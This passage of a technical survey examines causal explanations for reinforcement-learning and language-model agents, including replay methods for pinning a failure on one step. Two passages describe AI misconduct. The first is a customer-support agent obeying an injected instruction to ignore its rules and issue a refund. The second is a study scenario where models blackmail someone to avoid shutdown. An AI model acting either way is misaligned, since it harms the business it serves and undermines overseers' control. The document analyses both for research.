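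Wang and colleagues then used Q-values to score every earlier feature and action for the fourth decision of a game. The hand had about the same importance at every step, because an extra point at any step is still one extra point at the fourth decision, unless it changes a decision along the way. For example, a player who starts with 6 and draws a 3, a 2 and a 4 reaches 9, 11 and 15, while one who starts with 7 and draws the same cards reaches 10, 12 and 16. The dealer's visible card also had constant importance, since it stays the same throughout the game.

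Earlier actions became more important the closer they were to the fourth decision. Wang and colleagues explain that an action in the distant past should generally have a smaller impact. That may be true in many environments, but it's a doubtful explanation here, because a card stays in the hand just as an extra point does. In the example above, leaving out the first card would lower the fourth hand by 3 and leaving out the second would lower it by 2, so the earlier draw matters more. Comparing drawing with sticking is also a problem, because if the player had stuck at the second step, the game would have ended and there would have been no fourth decision to explain. A rising curve from one game is weak evidence that the influence of actions fades with time.

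### Whether later decisions may respond

Between an early cause and the action to explain, the agent makes other decisions. The calculation can let these respond to the change, or it can hold them at what they really were. In the toy field, the choice makes a large difference by Wednesday:

| Effect of one extra unit of humidity on Monday | Tuesday's water | Wednesday's water |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions in between respond | 6.5 | 3.25 |
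| Decisions in between stay as they were | 6 | 0 |

Wang and colleagues let the agent's intermediate actions respond to the humidity, which is right for a farmer who asks what would have happened after a more humid Monday. Holding those actions fixed shows the humidity's effect through the field alone, but it also makes the agent act against its policy, because it would have given more water on a more humid Monday.

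The choice matters even more when several people or programs make the decisions. If they may all respond, whoever acted first gets credit or blame for all the later reactions.

### An action's effect on a patient

In *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2025) study how one agent's earlier action affects an outcome, such as whether a patient survives, rather than how it affects a later action. They separate the part of this effect that comes through later decisions from the rest.

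In the main example, a clinician and an AI assistant treat a simulated patient with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In each round the AI recommends one of eight treatments, and the clinician accepts or overrides it. Treatment succeeds if the patient survives for 20 rounds or leaves hospital earlier. In one failed case, the clinician followed the AI's recommendation of mechanical ventilation at step 10. If the clinician had given vasopressors, which raise blood pressure, treatment would have succeeded with probability 0.82.

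To divide this effect, Triantafyllou and colleagues compare three cases:

- Y(real) is the outcome that occurred.
- Y(agents) is the outcome if the patient had received the original treatment at step 10, but the clinician and the AI had afterwards acted as they would have following the alternative.
- Y(alternative) is the outcome if the patient had received the alternative treatment and everything had responded.

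The theorem then says

Y(alternative) − Y(real) = [Y(agents) − Y(real)] + [Y(alternative) − Y(agents)]

The first bracket is the effect through later actions, and the second is the effect through the patient's condition, which the paper writes as minus the effect of the reverse change. The equation is true by arithmetic because Y(agents) cancels out, so the important choice is which middle case to use.

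For this patient, the chance of success is 0 in the real case, 0.374 in the middle case and 0.82 in the alternative. Later actions therefore account for 0.374 of the effect (45.6 percent), and the patient's condition accounts for the other 0.446 (54.4 percent). A different middle case, where the patient's condition responds and the later treatments stay the same, could give different percentages, because the two routes may interact and this version of the theorem counts any interaction as part of the condition's share.

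Triantafyllou and colleagues use Shapley values to give the clinician and the AI shares of the effect that passes through later actions. They use intrinsic contribution to divide the effect that passes through the patient's later states among those states, and nearly all of it goes to the state at step 13. They suggest using such results to assign blame. A clinician can perhaps foresee how a treatment will affect the patient but not how an unfamiliar AI will react. Leaving out the AI's reactions reduces the clinician's share of the blame for the action at step 10 to 73.5 percent.

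A larger test covered 8,728 alternative actions that would each have raised the chance of success by at least 0.8. The simulated clinician's share of the effect fell to zero as the clinician came to trust the AI completely. This is a useful check on the method, because a clinician who never overrides the AI has no influence on the treatment.

In another experiment, a language model planner told two simulated robots which objects to collect and where to deliver them. The researchers forced one robot to pick up a green object instead of a pink one, and the planner responded by sending it to a different destination. The planner got no credit for how this change affected the reward, because it couldn't act on the environment itself. All the credit for later actions went to the robot that followed its instructions. This is a weakness when an investigator wants to know whether a manager's orders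 mattered.

The results also depend on assumptions about noise that can't be tested from the records, similar to those needed for counterfactual crop grades. The idea of sending an effect through chosen agents comes from an earlier paper, *Agent-Specific Effects* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024).

The same split could explain a later action if that action replaced the outcome. The actions that respond in the middle case would then have to exclude it. Otherwise Y(agents) would equal Y(alternative), and the environment's share would always be zero.

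### The steps of a language-model agent

A language-model agent also works in steps. It reads the history so far, calls a tool such as a search engine or a payment system, reads the result and decides what to do next. When it fails, developers usually want to know which step was responsible, so here too they are normally explaining an outcome.

*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) describes a customer-support agent that receives a message containing a hidden instruction to ignore its rules and issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, issues the refund and writes a polite confirmation. Shah argues that blaming the step that issued the refund would be a mistake, because it only carried out a decision from the step before.

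Shah's method replays the run up to a chosen step and intervenes there. It can resample the agent's action from the same model, force a particular action, replace a tool's result, edit the history or switch to another model. It then continues the run from that step many times with fresh randomness and compares how often the run ends badly.

Redrawing a step and rerunning the chain from there lets every later decision respond, but it also draws each of those decisions again at random. If the first step is irrelevant and the second decides the outcome, redrawing the first also redraws the second, so the first appears to matter. Shah therefore looks for the point of commitment, the latest step at which redrawing still has a detectable effect on the outcome. A separate calculation uses Shapley values to divide responsibility for failures that need two mistakes. In a simulated case with a known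 answer, it assigned 0.44 and 0.45 to the two responsible steps and about 0 to an irrelevant one.

The alternative to rerunning the agent is to have a language model read the transcript and name the step. Shah cites an outdated figure of about 14 percent for how often the model names the labelled step. *CatchBench* (2026) reports 45 percent for GPT-5.5, and repeated runs of newer models on one fixed setup ranged from 45 to 50 percent.

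### Fresh or original randomness

*Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (Mahale, 2026), a single-author draft from September, proposes a different solution to the problem of irrelevant steps. Its method lets later decisions respond to the change but reuses the random numbers from the original run. This is the same principle as keeping the noise terms in the irrigation example.

Mahale compares the two approaches on an invented chain of four steps, each with a result of 0 or 1:

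- Step 0 is a coin toss that affects nothing.
- Step 1 is a coin toss standing for a retrieval, such as looking up a document.
- Step 2 is another coin toss that affects nothing.
- Step 3 is a tool call that copies the result of step 1 with probability 0.9 and reverses it otherwise.

The outcome is half the result of step 1 plus half the result of step 3. In the run we want to explain, the steps gave 0, 1, 1 and 1, so the outcome was 1.

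With fresh randomness, redrawing step 0 also redraws steps 1 and 3. Each then averages 0.5, so the average outcome is 0.5 and step 0 scores −0.50. Redrawing step 1 gives the same average and score. A step with no influence therefore looks as important as the decisive one, and Mahale proves that this happens in every run of the chain.

With the original randomness, redrawing step 0 changes nothing, so step 0 scores 0. Redrawing step 1 gives 0 half the time. Step 3 then copies that 0, just as it copied step 1's value in the real run, so the outcome is 0. The other half of the time, the outcome stays at 1. The average outcome is 0.5, so step 1 again scores −0.50.

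We can split that score into direct and indirect effects by holding step 3 at 1. The outcome is then 0.5 if step 1 gives 0, and 1 if step 1 gives 1, so the average is 0.75. The direct effect is −0.25, and the remaining −0.25 passes through step 3.

| Step | Fresh randomness | Original randomness | Direct | Mediated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0: no influence | −0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1: retrieval | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
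| 2: no influence | −0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3: tool call | −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.05 | 0 |

The direct effect depends on an unlikely event. The calculation always holds step 3 at 1 when step 1 gives 0, though step 3 would normally return 1 only one time in ten in that case. Mahale recommends reporting how plausible the held steps are separately for cases where the intervention changed the action. Averaged over all cases, their plausibility is always one half, however reliable the tool call is.

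Mahale also ran Shah's rule on 60 simulated runs of this chain. The rule chose the tool call every time, but the retrieval had the largest effect with the original randomness in 52 runs. Mahale considers both answers defensible. The tool call is the last step at which the outcome could still have changed, and the retrieval supplied the information that the tool call used. But the result fits poorly with Shah's refund example, where blaming the step that carries out a decision is supposed to be the mistake. The rule makes this mistake whenever that step has a small but detectable chance of doing something else.

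### When a score of zero is misleading

A step can score zero with the original randomness and still have had an influence, although a step with no influence always scores zero. In one run in ten, step 3 reverses the result of step 1 instead of copying it. If step 1 gave 1 in such a run, step 3 gave 0 and the outcome was 0.5. If step 1 had given 0, the same random number would have made step 3 give 1, and the outcome would still have been 0.5. The retrieval in step 1 scores zero because its direct effect and its effect through step 3 cancel. The direct effect, measured by holding step 3 fixed, is −0.25.

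Redrawing step 1 with fresh randomness doesn't help in these runs, because the average outcome is also 0.5. The two routes cancel exactly only if they have equal weight. With unequal weights, the retrieval's score can be small but is never zero.

A step can also score zero because it always makes the same choice. If step 3 copied step 1 every time, redrawing step 3 would never change its action, so all its measured effects would be zero even though half the outcome depends on it. Mahale therefore wants each score reported with the rate at which redrawing changed the action. If that rate is zero, it would be more informative to force a different action, which Shah's method also allows.

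*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) offers another way to remove the false effect of irrelevant steps. It compares models by how well they repair failed runs in a simulated back office. A model chooses one step and a replacement action, and the original agent continues five times from there. The benchmark then subtracts a placebo's success rate from that of these continuations. In the placebo, the agent repeats its original action at that step and continues five times. Both sets of continuations use fresh randomness, so its effects cancel on average.

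A placebo would work well on Mahale's chain. Keeping step 1 at 1 and redrawing everything later gives an average outcome of 0.95, while redrawing step 1 as well gives 0.5, so step 1, the retrieval, scores −0.45. Steps 0 and 2 score 0, and the tool call scores −0.05. The retrieval gets the same score in runs where step 3 reversed its result, and the method doesn't require saved random numbers. However, the score describes an action's usual effect, which may differ from its effect in this run. With only five continuations, the score is also imprecise, because each success rate can only be a multiple of 20%.

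Without a placebo correction for comparison, a method may hold a step responsible when a rerun succeeded by chance. *CausalFlow* (2026) asks a language model for several corrections to a step, reruns all later steps after each one, and counts the step as responsible if any rerun succeeds. If each rerun has a 10 percent chance of succeeding regardless of the correction, trying five corrections gives an irrelevant step a 41 percent chance of being counted as responsible.

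### What the record must contain

To reuse the original randomness, somebody must have saved it. Mahale lists twelve requirements for records, which include the following:

- the order of the steps, and which earlier output each one used
- the inputs and outputs of every step
- a fixed rule for judging the outcome that doesn't rely on a language model
- the source of each random number, tied to the run and the step and not to the order in which the program happened to ask for it
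- the probabilities from which the model drew its words
- the versions of the model, software and hardware
- the outside information that each tool read, and when
- whether it is safe to run each tool again

Recording the source of the random numbers adds almost no overhead if the designers plan for it, but nobody can add it afterwards. Saving the probabilities adds the most overhead, but it matters because the same random number can produce different words once the context has changed. Suppose a model chooses among three words with probabilities 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4, and after a change the probabilities are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. If each word gets a segment of the line from 0 to 1, in that order, a shared random number picks the same word 60 percent of the time. With both sets of probabilities, one can arrange the draws so that the words agree 80 percent of the time, the highest rate possible. In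 Mahale's simulations with a vocabulary of 100,000 words, the words agreed 0.4 percent of the time with the first method and 82 percent with the second. But the two methods also rest on different assumptions about what would have happened, so the choice can affect the answer as well as its precision.

Setting a model to always choose the most likely word doesn't remove the randomness either. Mahale cites a test in which a model set this way answered the same prompt 1,000 times and gave 80 different answers, because the computation varied slightly with server load.

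Mahale's interest in records comes from European law. Since August 2, 2026, people affected by certain high-risk AI decisions, such as credit assessments, have had a right to an explanation of the system's role. The duty to keep logs for these systems doesn't apply until December 2, 2027, and the law sets no minimum content for most of these systems' logs. Mahale planned to test whether the usual logs identify the steps that mattered, but had no live system, so the evidence comes from invented chains.

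A replay can go wrong if the snapshot it starts from is incomplete. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) saved snapshots of a simulated environment in which tools sometimes fail at random, then restored each snapshot five times and continued with a fixed series of actions. The five copies agreed with one another in all 24 states tested, but they differed from the original run in 9 states when tools failed 5 percent of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20 percent of the time. Comparing the copies only with one another would therefore have missed the error. The snapshots had left out the current position in the random number sequence, and restoring it removed every difference.

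Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, replayed 71 failed runs in AppWorld, a simulated set of phone and web applications. They reproduced 42 using the recorded settings, and 68 when they also reset the random numbers before every interaction. Most of the gap came from harmless differences in printed text, and the reset produced only four more runs with matching databases and test results. But in one run, both reconstructions passed every check and still behaved differently afterwards. The same short program added a playlist in one and was refused access in the other, because the list of expired login tokens was stored outside the database.

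Pakhomov and Nijkamp also discuss experiments that freeze the environment and edit only the history the agent sees. These experiments measure a direct effect of the history. If an earlier mistake also damaged a file, correcting the transcript but leaving the file damaged creates a situation that could never have occurred. To measure the mistake's total effect, an experimenter has to go back to before it happened.

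### Ideas that come back

Letting later steps respond causes a further difficulty when the steps are sentences in a model's reasoning. If someone removes a sentence, the model may make the same point later, so the sentence seems unimportant. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues studied this in *Thought Branches* (2025), using a test scenario where models blackmail somebody to avoid being shut down. They removed one sentence at a time, let the model continue 100 times, and compared the final decisions. All types of sentence had fairly similar effects.

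They then counted only continuations in which the removed idea never returned. Sentences that formed a plan now stood out for their effect on the decision, while statements about self-preservation had almost none. This method is a compromise between letting the later steps respond and holding them fixed, since they can change in any way except by bringing back the removed idea. One weakness is that continuations in which an idea never returns may be unusual in other ways too.

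The same researchers traced an indirect effect through a chain of reasoning. They gave a model 40 multiple-choice questions with a hint towards a wrong answer, such as a professor's opinion, and selected reasoning that followed the hint without mentioning it. They then copied the first few sentences of that reasoning into a prompt without the hint and let the model finish. The more sentences they copied, the more often the model gave the hinted answer. Since the new prompt didn't contain the hint, the hint's influence must have come through the copied sentences. The rate usually rose gradually, so no single sentence was responsible for most of that influence.

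Some failures have no decisive step. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, replayed 596 failed runs of customer-service agents to find the earliest action after which the task could no longer succeed. They found one in only 66 runs, or 11 percent. In most of the others, the agent gave up while it could still have reached the goal. Existing datasets often label the last step as decisive in such cases, so a rule that always names the last step matches the label 67 to 96 percent of the time, even though it ignores what happened in the run. When replay confirms a decisive step, the rule does little better than chance at finding it.

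## Checking whether the indirect part is real

If the equations behind a published example are available, the cheapest way to check its indirect effects is to work them out by hand.

### Recomputing the irrigation example

Wang and colleagues' main example is a simulated field on a day with precipitation P = 0.07, humidity H = 0.12, crop weight C = 0.44 and solar radiation D = 0.70. The agent gave the field I = 0.67 units of water. Wang and colleagues report that humidity scores higher with their method than with a saliency method, because a change in humidity also changes the crop's weight. They don't give a number for the difference.

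Their appendix prints the equations of the simulation:

H = 0.3·H(previous) + 0.7·P

C = C(previous) + 0.07·(1 − (0.4H + 0.6I − D²)²) + 0.03·U

I = (D² − 0.4H)·(1.6C + 0.2) / 0.6

U is a random number between 0 and 1. The last equation is the policy, and it reproduces the printed action:

I = (0.49 − 0.048) × (0.704 + 0.2) / 0.6 = 0.442 × 0.904 / 0.6 = 0.67

Per unit of humidity, the direct effect is:

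−0.4 × 0.904 / 0.6 = −0.60

The saliency score is therefore 0.60. The route through the crop is the product of two slopes. An extra unit of crop weight adds 1.6 × 0.442 / 0.6 = 1.18 units of water. The other slope, from humidity to crop weight, depends on how much water the crop already had, because growth is fastest when 0.4H + 0.6I equals D². If the I in this expression is the previous day's water, which avoids the cycle noted earlier, the slope is

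−0.056 × (0.048 + 0.6·I(previous) − 0.49) = 0.025 − 0.034·I(previous)

| Water given the day before | Direct effect of humidity | Effect through crop weight | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.603 | +0.029 | −0.574 |
| 0.5 | −0.603 | +0.009 | −0.593 |
| 0.74 | −0.603 | 0 | −0.603 |
| 1 | −0.603 | −0.010 | −0.613 |

If the crop was short of water, humid air helps it grow. The agent then gives the heavier crop more water, which offsets a little of humidity's direct reduction in watering, so the crop route lowers humidity's importance by up to 5 percent. The crop had too much water only if the agent gave it more than about 0.74 units the day before. In that case, humidity slows its growth and both routes reduce the watering. The crop route then raises humidity's importance, but by at most about 3 percent, because the policy could hardly have given more than 1.2 units the day before.

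Wang and colleagues make the same claim about radiation, and the result is similar. Radiation's direct effect is 2.11, and the route through the crop adds between −0.10 and +0.04 as the previous watering goes from 0 to 1.

The difference from the paper could have several causes. The agent may have watered heavily the day before, in which case the paper is right about the direction, but the increase is tiny. A larger increase could come from the fitted model. Wang and colleagues computed their scores from small neural networks, not the printed equations. The networks had three layers of four units and learned the equations from data. If the network's slope from humidity to water were wrong by 5 percent, the error would be as large as the crop route's whole contribution. The paper's inconsistent values for the step δ can't explain the difference if the equations are exact. With no water the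 day before, a step of 0.1 gives a score of 0.57, the same as a very small step.

Rain is a far better demonstration of an indirect effect than the route through the crop. The policy never reads precipitation, so a saliency method can't score it. A unit of rain adds 0.7 units of humidity, which changes the watering by 0.7 × (−0.60) = −0.42. Including the crop route only moves this to between −0.40 and −0.43.

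The crop route can matter on other days. In full sun and completely dry air, with a crop of almost no weight and no water the day before, humidity has a direct effect of −0.13 and an indirect effect of +0.15 through the crop. The total is slightly positive, so a saliency score would mislead about the effect of a more humid day.

### Lunar Lander and the features that should not change

Wang and colleagues' scores for the Lunar Lander spacecraft differed from saliency scores only for position and angle, which also affect the action through leg contact. A correct calculation should produce this result, because their graph gives no other feature an extra route to the action within the same step. A difference for vertical speed, for example, would have revealed a mistake in the program. But this test only checks that the calculation follows the graph, so the program could pass even if the graph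 were wrong.

The craft's height allows a stricter test. Tilting the craft slightly in mid-air doesn't make a leg touch the ground, so the indirect part of the angle's score should be zero until the craft is close to landing. Wang and colleagues divide one landing into free fall until about step 70, adjustment until about step 170, and then touchdown, so in that landing the indirect part should appear only around touchdown.

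Their model can't pass this test in general, because its linear regression for leg contact gives the angle the same effect on contact at every height. Any indirect effect in mid-air is therefore an artefact, and it disappears only where the leg inputs don't affect the policy's output. Wang and colleagues interpret the angle's higher score as a sign that the agent actively manages its landing angle. They may be right, but the regression could have produced a higher score anyway. One could check this by tilting the craft in the simulator and seeing whether a leg touches the ground.

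### Making the change in the simulator

For a simulated agent, the best test of an indirect effect is generally to rerun the day from the start with higher humidity and the same random numbers, let the crop grow, and record how much water the agent gives. The change from the original run is the total effect, measured without a fitted equation. Repeating the new run with the original humidity fed to the policy leaves only the indirect part. If the fitted model predicted something else, it is wrong. The survey *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (da Costa Cunha, Liu and colleagues, 2025) also recommends checking a causal model against interventions that were not used to fit it.

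Researchers have rarely tested explanations of agents in this way. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) collected 46 claims about agents' behaviour that 11 papers had based on saliency maps. Only 3 came with any further experimental evidence. They then tested some typical claims using versions of Atari games whose state they could change directly.

In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball to knock out bricks, the saliency map highlighted a tunnel through the bricks, which fitted a popular explanation that agents learn to aim at tunnels. Atrey and colleagues shifted the bricks and the tunnel sideways. If this explanation were right, the highlighting should have followed the tunnel, but its strength depended on where the tunnel was. In Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man, the displayed score was often as salient as the player's own figure. Atrey and colleagues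 changed the displayed score in four ways, for example by fixing it or making it count down. The agent's performance dropped by very different amounts, while the saliency of the score stayed much the same. The map correctly suggested that the agent used the score, but gave almost no information about how.

A more common test removes the features that an explanation marks as important and measures how much worse the agent performs. *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes this as the usual way to measure fidelity, meaning how closely an explanation reflects the policy. When the test removes only the policy's inputs, a feature that acts only through other features will fail it even if its score is correct. Rain, for example, has a correct score of 0.42, but the test can't remove it because it isn't an input to the irrigation policy.

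The same applies to *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (2026), a benchmark based on the survival game Crafter. It includes three policies, one trained to seek diamonds, one to hoard items and one to avoid attacking monsters. A language model reads an explanation and predicts what the policy will do in a new state, and the explanation's score is the accuracy of these predictions. This is a good test of whether an explanation describes the policy. But because the new state is given in full, the language model never has to work out how a change in one feature would have changed another. Testing the indirect part would require giving the model the old state and a single change in the world, then asking what the policy would do after that change had affected everything else.

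### Altering arrows and refitting equations

If nobody can rerun the environment, one can still test how much a score depends on each doubtful arrow by deleting or reversing the arrow and recalculating. In the irrigation example, deleting the arrow from humidity to crop weight changes humidity's effect by at most about 0.03, while deleting the arrow from rain to humidity reduces rain's effect from 0.42 to zero. Rain's score therefore depends entirely on one arrow, which is acceptable here because the simulator's own equation contains it. Such dependence can be a serious problem, as in the car example, where reversing one arrow removed a feature's whole score.

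A change in the scores when the graph is edited doesn't by itself count against a method. *Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (2026) tests single additions and deletions in a graph with 12 features and 26 arrows, and notes that complete insensitivity to the graph would be undesirable. An explanation that depends on the order of causes should change when that order changes.

Michiels and colleagues measured the damage from different kinds of error in simulated gene data. They scored how well their method ranked the genes that really drove the simulation, where 0 is no better than a random ranking and 100 is perfect. With the correct graph the score was 97.8. They then altered a quarter, half or three quarters of the arrows among the driving genes:

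| Change to the graph | 25% of arrows | 50% of arrows | 75% of arrows |
|---|---|---|---|
| True arrows removed | 93.3 | 89.5 | 70.4 |
| True arrows reversed | 78.6 | 61.8 | 50.7 |
| False arrows added | 96.4 | 95.4 | 93.9 |

Reversed arrows did the most harm and false ones the least. Michiels and colleagues suggest that a false arrow matches nothing in the data, so the fitted equation gives it almost no weight. But they always kept the true arrows when they added false ones, so the result may not justify drawing an arrow whenever in doubt. If a true cause is missing, the equation can attribute its influence to a false arrow. In the earlier example, leaving clouds out of the graph would give a false arrow from humidity to radiation a substantial weight, and humidity would appear to have an indirect effect that doesn't exist.

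The equations can be wrong even if the graph is right. In another simulation, Michiels and colleagues compared indirect effects from the true equations with those from fitted ones. With every cause included, the typical error was about 29 percent of the effect's size. When they left out one of a variable's two causes, the error rose to between 74 and 79 percent. Where two causes multiplied each other's influence, the errors grew with the product of the two causes, because the fitted equations could only add influences. An indirect effect can therefore be off by about a third even when nothing has obviously gone wrong, so a ranking that depends on small differences between indirect effects isn't reliable. *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* (2025), which proposes a faster way to compute a kind of causal Shapley value, similarly warns that errors in the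 fitted model can carry over into the scores.

Wang and colleagues suggest reporting how uncertain each score is, and separating the uncertainty due to the environment's randomness from that due to the model's imperfections. A simple way to estimate the model's share is to refit the equations many times, each time on a different random selection of the recorded runs. Selecting whole runs is better than selecting single steps, because neighbouring steps are so alike that they add little information. If the estimated effect through the crop then varied between −0.04 and +0.05, its direction should be reported as unknown. Refitting with a different type of equation also helps, because a linear model and a neural network tend to have different errors. Neither check can detect a wrong arrow, because every refit would include it.

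### Tests that almost anything would pass

Da Costa Cunha and colleagues also tested their own method. It learns to predict an agent's next state from the current state and action, then scores each feature by how strongly it affects the prediction. The scores varied 82 percent less between similar states than random scores did. The reduction was 96 percent for CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart, and 68 percent for Lunar Lander.

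Any explanation should be more stable than random numbers. A method that gave every feature the same score in every state would not vary at all, so it would be far more stable than da Costa Cunha and colleagues' method. It would have been useful to compare their method with a saliency method, or with the same method after reversing some of the arrows.

The scores also measure the wrong thing for explaining an action. The formula includes each feature's effect on the next state but not the policy, so an agent trying to balance the pole and one trying to drop it would get identical scores if they took the same actions in the same states. The pole's angle came out as the most important feature for CartPole, which makes physical sense but doesn't show what the agent responds to. The predicted next states had a correlation of 0.997 with the real ones, but little changes in one step, so predicting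 no change would probably also give a high correlation.

### When the state is an image

These checks are of little use unless the graph has sensible features, and an image doesn't supply them. Wang and colleagues list high-dimensional states, particularly images, as a limitation of their method. *Causal State Distillation for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Lu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) goes further and describes that method as limited to unusual cases with abstract states.

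The number of variables is part of the problem. An image of 84 by 84 pixels has 7,056 variables and almost 50 million possible arrows between them. But Michiels and colleagues handled up to 6,941 genes using a graph taken from existing biological knowledge, so size alone doesn't rule out counting indirect effects.

The more serious problem is that pixels don't affect one another. Atrey and colleagues describe a game's hidden state as the cause of the whole picture, which the network turns into an action. When the ball moves, some pixels go dark and others light up, but neither change causes the other. A correct graph of the pixels therefore has no same-step edges, and every pixel's total effect within the step equals its direct effect. Blurring a patch of the picture also leaves the ball where it was and produces an image the game could never have drawn.

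If the simulator gives access to the hidden state, one can change the ball's position there and let the game redraw the picture. The features are then objects and positions, and the graph can connect them in the usual way. Such an intervention may still be what Atrey and colleagues call "fat-hand", meaning that it accidentally alters something else that matters. For example, moving the player also changes its distance from every enemy. This needn't be an error when the aim is a total effect, because the distances really would change, but it is an error to attribute the result to the player's location alone.

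When the hidden state isn't available, a second network has to find the features. Lu and colleagues' method learns a set of hidden factors while the agent is training, and selects those needed to predict each part of the reward and to choose actions. This works on images, but it loses the main advantage of the irrigation example, which is that everybody knows what humidity is. A person has to work out what each learned factor stands for, and checking the arithmetic won't reveal a mistake in that interpretation.

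### What people do with causal explanations

An indirect effect can be real without helping the person who reads about it. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* reports the best-known human study of causal explanations for agents. The 120 participants watched clips of an agent playing StarCraft II and could ask why it did or didn't take an action. A quarter of them got no explanation, and a quarter were told that the action was likely to increase some relevant variable. The rest got either shorter or more detailed causal explanations. Everyone then predicted the agent's next action in eight new clips. A correct answer earned 2 points and "I don't know" earned 1, so someone who answered "I don't know" every time would score 8 out of 16.

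| Explanation | Average score out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Causal, shorter version | 10.90 |
| Causal, detailed version | 10.20 |
| Relevant variable | 8.97 |
| None | 8.53 |

The shorter causal version did significantly better than both no explanation and the relevant-variable statement. The detailed version did not, but it also wasn't significantly different from the shorter one. Participants rated the shorter causal explanations as more complete and satisfying than the relevant-variable ones, but there was no significant effect on trust.

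This is good evidence that causal chains can help people predict what an agent will do, but the chains led from the action to the reward. A typical explanation was that the agent built supply depots to destroy more enemy units and buildings. An indirect effect of humidity leads from an earlier cause to the action. Knowing an agent's goal probably helps people predict its next move more than knowing what produced its current state, so the result may not apply to indirect effects like this one. The explanations also contained no importance scores.

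Participants' opinions of an explanation are weaker evidence than their predictions. Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, trained agents to play Ms. Pacman with four goals, such as eating dots or losing a life as fast as possible. They then asked 100 people to identify the goal with the help of four kinds of explanation. People answered correctly 53.0 percent of the time with clips of similar moments from the agent's training, 34.9 percent with a forecast of its rewards, 28.7 percent with a description of its next action, and 22.5 percent with a saliency map. Guessing would be expected to give 25 percent. People's ratings of how well they understood each explanation did not correlate with their accuracy.

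The saliency map came from Puri and colleagues' method, which had helped chess players solve puzzles. Those players only had to find the next move, whereas a goal becomes clear over many moves. An explanation that helps with one question can be useless for another, so a study of indirect effects should ask about changes in the world. The eight strategy-game players who used CausalXRL's graphs answered such questions, but they saw arrows between features rather than a total score for each feature.

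Causal explanations may also help only a little. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley, 2026) describes an experiment by Warren and colleagues in which people learned to predict outcomes about blood alcohol. They were right 63.6 percent of the time after counterfactual explanations, 61.4 percent after causal ones and 59.0 percent after none. Detecting differences this small takes many participants, so Kenny and colleagues tested whether language models could replace some of them. In one comparison, where the differences between explanations were small for people too, only 5 of 14 models clearly agreed with the human ranking.

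Psychologists have studied which link in a chain people name as the cause, though with everyday events instead of AI agents. Hilton, McClure and Sutton (2010), in *Selecting Explanations from Causal Chains*, found that people tended to prefer the most recent cause when a chain consisted of physical events, but went back to an earlier cause when it was a human action. If farmers follow this pattern, they would attribute heavy watering to the weight of the crop, not to the humidity that made it grow, but might name a neighbour's action if the neighbour had fertilized the field. That would be a reason to name the crop as the route when showing humidity's indirect effect, since a large score for humidity alone may not match how the farmer thinks.

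No published study appears to have tested with human participants whether importance scores that include indirect effects are useful. Wang and colleagues left human evaluation to future work, and the robot-arm study involved no users. In *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs*, Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026) plan a benchmark that needs no human participants. A language model would use each explanation method to find and repair a fault in an agent, and the repaired agent's reward would show how much the explanation had helped. If the faults were inside the policy, the benchmark would probably favour explanations based on direct effects.

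A fairly simple study with people could show one group the direct effects for the irrigation agent, a second group the total effects, and a third group both. Everyone would then predict the agent's watering after a sensor error and after a change in the weather. Direct effects should help with the sensor question and total effects with the weather question. If the third group did no better than the others, separating the routes would not be worth the extra numbers, at least for these two questions.
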